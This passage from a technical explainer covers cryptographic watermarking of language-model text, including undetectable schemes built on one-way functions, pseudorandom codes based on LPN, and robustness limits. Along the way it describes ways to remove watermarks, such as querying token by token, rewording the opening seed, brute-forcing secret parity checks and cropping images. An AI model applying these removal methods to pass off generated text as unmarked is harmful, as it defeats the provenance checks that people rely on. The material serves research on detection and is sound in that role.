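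Another premise is that the measure of quality doesn't depend on the key. If the provider publishes the key, anyone can run the detector, so the watermark is no longer undetectable. Christ and colleagues point out that ordinary users still lose nothing, because publishing the key doesn't change the text. However, someone who knows the key could search for prompts that the model answers unusually badly under that key, and the guarantee doesn't cover prompts chosen this way.

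### Using the opening as a seed

Schemes that hash the last few tokens fail this definition because the same short contexts recur and produce the same scores each time. Christ and colleagues avoid this repetition by using a much longer context and measuring how unpredictable it is.

The scheme first converts each token into binary digits, about 17 per token for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. The sampler then writes the opening of the reply with ordinary randomness, adding up −log₂ of the probability of each digit it writes. When the total reaches λ bits, the opening becomes a seed r. For each later position j, the sampler computes a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1 from the key, r and j. It writes a 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise.

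The detector has no record of where the opening ends, so it tries every possible endpoint. For each candidate seed, it recomputes the numbers u and adds ln(1/u) for every 1 in the remaining text and ln(1/(1 − u)) for every 0. If the text is watermarked and the seed is correct, the mean of each term rises from 1 to 1 + H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the digit in nats.

Two replies use the same pseudorandom numbers only if they have the same opening. With λ = 80, each opening has probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰, so the chance that any two of a billion replies share an opening is below one in a million. Pseudorandom numbers for different openings look independent to anyone without the key. The construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but almost all of cryptography depends on them.

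However, the opening carries no watermark. Eighty bits are about 55 nats, so a text with 0.1 nats of entropy per token would be unmarked for about the first 555 tokens. The proof also sets a very high detection threshold, λ standard deviations above the mean. With λ = 80 and one nat per token, watermarked text would need roughly 109,000 tokens to reach it. A provider could choose a much lower threshold and accept a small false positive rate instead of a negligible one.

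A second version can also detect the watermark in an excerpt. It starts again with a new seed whenever the text has accumulated enough entropy, so the detector needs only an unbroken passage long enough to contain a seed and the watermarked text after it.

### A difference that is there but hard to find

The bound on per-key distortion applies to these watermarks too. The detector is a test that separates the watermarked distribution from the original, but an observer without the key doesn't know which test to run.

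Christ and colleagues prove that an observer with unlimited computing power could always detect the watermark without the key. The observer collects replies from the watermarked and unwatermarked models, runs the detector on them with every possible key, and looks for a key with which it flags many more replies from one model than from the other. If the key has 128 bits and the detector catches nearly all watermarked replies, about 1,300 replies from each model are enough for their proof. But a computer that tested a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try all 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them.

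This also explains why undetectable watermarks don't contradict the theorem of Wu and colleagues that repeating a prompt under a fixed key reveals any watermark that can be detected with the key. That theorem is about total variation distance, which is defined over all possible tests, no matter how long they take to find or run.

An observer without the key can discover a watermark in predictable text, even if the scheme relies on a hard computational problem. If a prompt has a hundred equally likely replies, for example, the observer could send it a few thousand times and see which replies were too common. Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme marks a noticeable share of replies with at most t bits of entropy, an observer can discover the watermark with a number of queries exponential in t. An undetectable watermark must therefore leave short and predictable answers almost entirely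 unmarked.

The relevant quantity here is the improbability of the reply the model actually wrote. A high average entropy doesn't help if most of it comes from rare replies, as in the earlier example of a prompt with one very likely reply.

The same limit makes it possible to remove any undetectable watermark. A user asks for only the first token of a reply, then for the next token given that beginning, and so on. No single token can carry a noticeable mark, so the finished text has none. The method requires an interface that lets the user specify how the reply begins. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, an 8,000-token reply would have cost about $960 this way instead of $0.48.

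### Pseudorandom codes

Rewording can destroy the watermark with much less effort. In the scheme of Christ and colleagues, changing one word of the opening changes the seed and every number computed from it. A shorter seed tolerates more changes but repeats sooner, the same trade-off as with a shorter hash window. With a seed of ℓ binary digits, the watermark survives only if clearly fewer than one digit in ℓ changes, and seeds start to repeat after about 2^(ℓ/2) passages.

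Christ and Gunn's solution is a pseudorandom code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover the message after some symbols have changed. That redundancy is normally easy to see, but in a pseudorandom code only someone with the key can recognise it. To everyone else, any number of codewords look like random strings.

The sampler draws a fresh codeword for each reply and uses its bits in place of random ones. If the model gives a 1 with probability 0.3, the sampler writes a 1 with probability 0.6 when the codeword bit is 1, and never when it is 0. Averaged over both values of the codeword bit, the probability of writing a 1 is still 0.3, and the text matches the codeword 80% of the time. If the model's probability is 0.01, the text matches only 51% of the time. The text is a copy of the codeword with errors, and editing adds more. The detector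 checks whether the text is still close enough to some codeword.

To build such a code, Christ and Gunn use secret parity checks. Each check names t positions whose bits add up to an even number in every codeword, apart from some deliberate noise. In a random string, about half of the checks hold. If a share e of the codeword's bits has changed, including the deliberate noise, the share that hold is

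1/2 + (1 − 2e)^t / 2.

With e = 20% and t = 5, 53.9% of the checks hold. If the checks are treated as independent, a detector needs about 3,600 of them for error rates of 1%, and the codeword must have at least that many bits. At that minimum length, there are only about 5 × 10¹⁵ possible checks, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. With t = 10, only 50.3% of the checks hold, so the detector needs about 590,000, and an attacker would face about 10⁵¹ possible checks. In the proof, t grows with the logarithm of the codeword's length, which keeps detection practical while making it infeasible for an attacker to try every check.

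The code's security depends on an assumption called learning parity with noise (LPN). Under this assumption, sums of secret bits look random to any efficient algorithm when some of the sums are randomly flipped. Christ and Gunn need either a stronger form of LPN, in which even algorithms running for about 2^√n steps fail (n is the problem size), or ordinary LPN together with a less-studied assumption called planted XOR. A reviewer pointed out that planted XOR was false at the settings in an earlier version of their paper, and they changed the settings.

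### Handling edits and predictable words

Deletions are harder for a code to handle than substitutions, because each deletion shifts every later bit to a new position. Christ and Gunn can handle random deletions only by assuming that the model's choices introduce errors evenly through the text. Golowich and Moitra remove this assumption by using a larger alphabet. Each symbol is the position of a 1 in a hidden binary codeword, so the order of the symbols doesn't matter, and inserting or deleting a symbol affects only one position in the codeword. Their code also handles edits chosen by an adversary.

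The drawback is that the text needs a lot of entropy. To embed such a symbol reliably, the model must have almost as many plausible next tokens as the code has positions. For 3,600 positions, that means about 8.2 nats of entropy per token, far more than ordinary prose offers. Golowich and Moitra suggest grouping several tokens into one larger symbol, which would give each symbol more entropy but produce fewer symbols.

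Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, reduce the requirement to one bit (0.69 nats) at a constant share of tokens, meaning that the model gave each of those tokens a probability of at most 1/2. Their sampler assigns a random bit to every token in the vocabulary and draws two candidates from p. If the candidates have different bits, it outputs the one whose bit matches the codeword. Otherwise, it picks one at random. This is one round of SynthID's tournament, with the codeword determining which bit wins.

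For a coin flip between two words, the candidates differ half the time, and when they do, their bits differ half the time. The output therefore matches the codeword with probability 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8. The sampler keeps the same assignment of bits for a whole codeword so that deleting a token doesn't change the bits of the others. This makes some blocks of text fail completely, such as a series of coin flips between two words that happen to have the same bit. But each block gets a new assignment, and the detector needs only one readable block.

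*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) constructs a binary code that tolerates insertions and deletions chosen by an adversary, even one who knows the key. The construction relies on a new assumption about codes whose symbols have been secretly rearranged. The table compares the schemes; a "constant share" doesn't shrink as the text gets longer.

| Scheme | Entropy needed | Edits tolerated | Hardness assumption |
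|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | about λ√L bits in an unbroken passage of L binary digits | cropping, if such a passage remains unchanged | one-way functions |
| Christ and Gunn | grows with the log of the vocabulary size, at a constant share of tokens | just under half of the binary digits changed at random; random deletions if errors are evenly spread | strong LPN, or LPN and planted XOR |
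| Golowich and Moitra | grows with log λ, at a constant share of tokens | a constant share of insertions, deletions and substitutions, chosen by an adversary | pseudorandom functions that read only a few input bits |
| *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* | as for Christ and Gunn | a small constant share of edits, chosen by an adversary | permuted codes |
| Mazor and colleagues | one bit at a constant share of tokens | just under half of the tokens replaced at random | strong LPN |

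The substitution results of Christ and Gunn and of Mazor and colleagues differ more than the table suggests, because changing one word alters a whole group of bits in the first scheme but only one bit of the codeword in the second. Mazor and colleagues also extend their method to random deletions and to a small share of adversarial edits, but this requires either the even-errors assumption, the permuted-codes assumption, or a code that nobody has built yet. They call the even-errors assumption unrealistic for natural language, where predictable words come in runs.

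*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves that no binary code can tolerate much more than half of its bits changing. For an alphabet of q symbols, the limit is a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols. With 1,000 symbols the limit is 99.9%, so a large alphabet allows much more editing if the text has enough entropy to use it.

### Robustness against observers without the key

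*Catch-22* (Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay, ICML 2026) studies the same conflict for watermarks in general. It analyzes how much KL divergence a watermark provides for distinguishing its output from ordinary text, how much of this remains after editing, and how much an observer without the key can exploit. Watermarks that change the model's probabilities leave a trace that grows with text length, but the paper finds no such trace for schemes that preserve the distribution.

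For watermarks that act on single tokens, *Catch-22* proves that the usable divergence shrinks quadratically with the share of the text left unedited. Suppose a red-green list makes 60% of the tokens green instead of 50%, and an editor replaces 30% of the text with unmarked words. The green rate falls to 57%, and the divergence from an even split falls from 0.020 to 0.010 nats per token. The excess over 50% is 0.7 times as large and the divergence about 0.7² = 0.49 times, so the detector needs about twice as much text. The provider could compensate by strengthening the bias, but this would also make the watermark easier for others to notice. The paper describes the result as a trilemma between robustness, stealth and reliable verification.

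The limits in *Catch-22* are information-theoretic, and whether an observer can reach them depends on computing power and access. This is why pseudorandom codes, which are both undetectable and robust, seem to escape this trilemma. When a distribution-preserving scheme is found to leave no trace, that must mean on average over keys or scores, because repeated prompts under a fixed key can expose the scheme unless it is also undetectable.

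The secrecy of a pseudorandom code also requires longer text. When a share e of the bits is wrong, the evidence from each t-bit parity check is proportional to (1 − 2e)^t, so the number of checks needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)^(2t). For a simple sum of token scores, the required length grows only as the inverse square of the remaining signal.

Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay propose estimating how heavily people will edit a text and choosing the type of watermark accordingly. In tests on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with paraphrased texts, this rule scored higher than any of eight types of watermark used alone. The score adds a measure of detection to a measure of stealth. A rule that can switch between types has a built-in advantage on such a score, and weighting the two measures differently could change which type the rule selects.

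### From asymptotic proofs to real models

The theorems about undetectable schemes are asymptotic. They show that errors become negligible as λ grows, but not how long a text must be for a false positive rate of, say, 0.1%. The parity-check formula suggests that predictable text might have to be very long. If 20% of the tokens are coin flips and the rest are certain, the method of Mazor and colleagues matches the codeword at 52.5% of positions on average. With t = 5, reaching error rates of 1% at that match rate would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ checks, and the codeword would need at least that many positions. The bounds based on entropy alone would allow detection from a few dozen tokens. Better codes might close much of this gap. Smaller values of t would shorten the codeword but make the secret checks easier to find.

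Researchers have used pseudorandom codes to watermark images, where one output contains many more random choices than a short text. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* tested an image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song and found that cropping and resizing a picture changed about half of the encoded bits. This reliably erased the watermark, although the picture looked the same.

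For text, *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) reports an implementation and experiments with a watermark designed to be robust and impossible to forge. An implementation has to replace a "negligible" error rate with a number, and this one uses e^(−λ), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for λ = 20. But a small error rate doesn't establish that an attack would take an infeasible amount of computation at the same settings. The computation needed depends on the best known attacks on the particular code, at the length a real reply allows.
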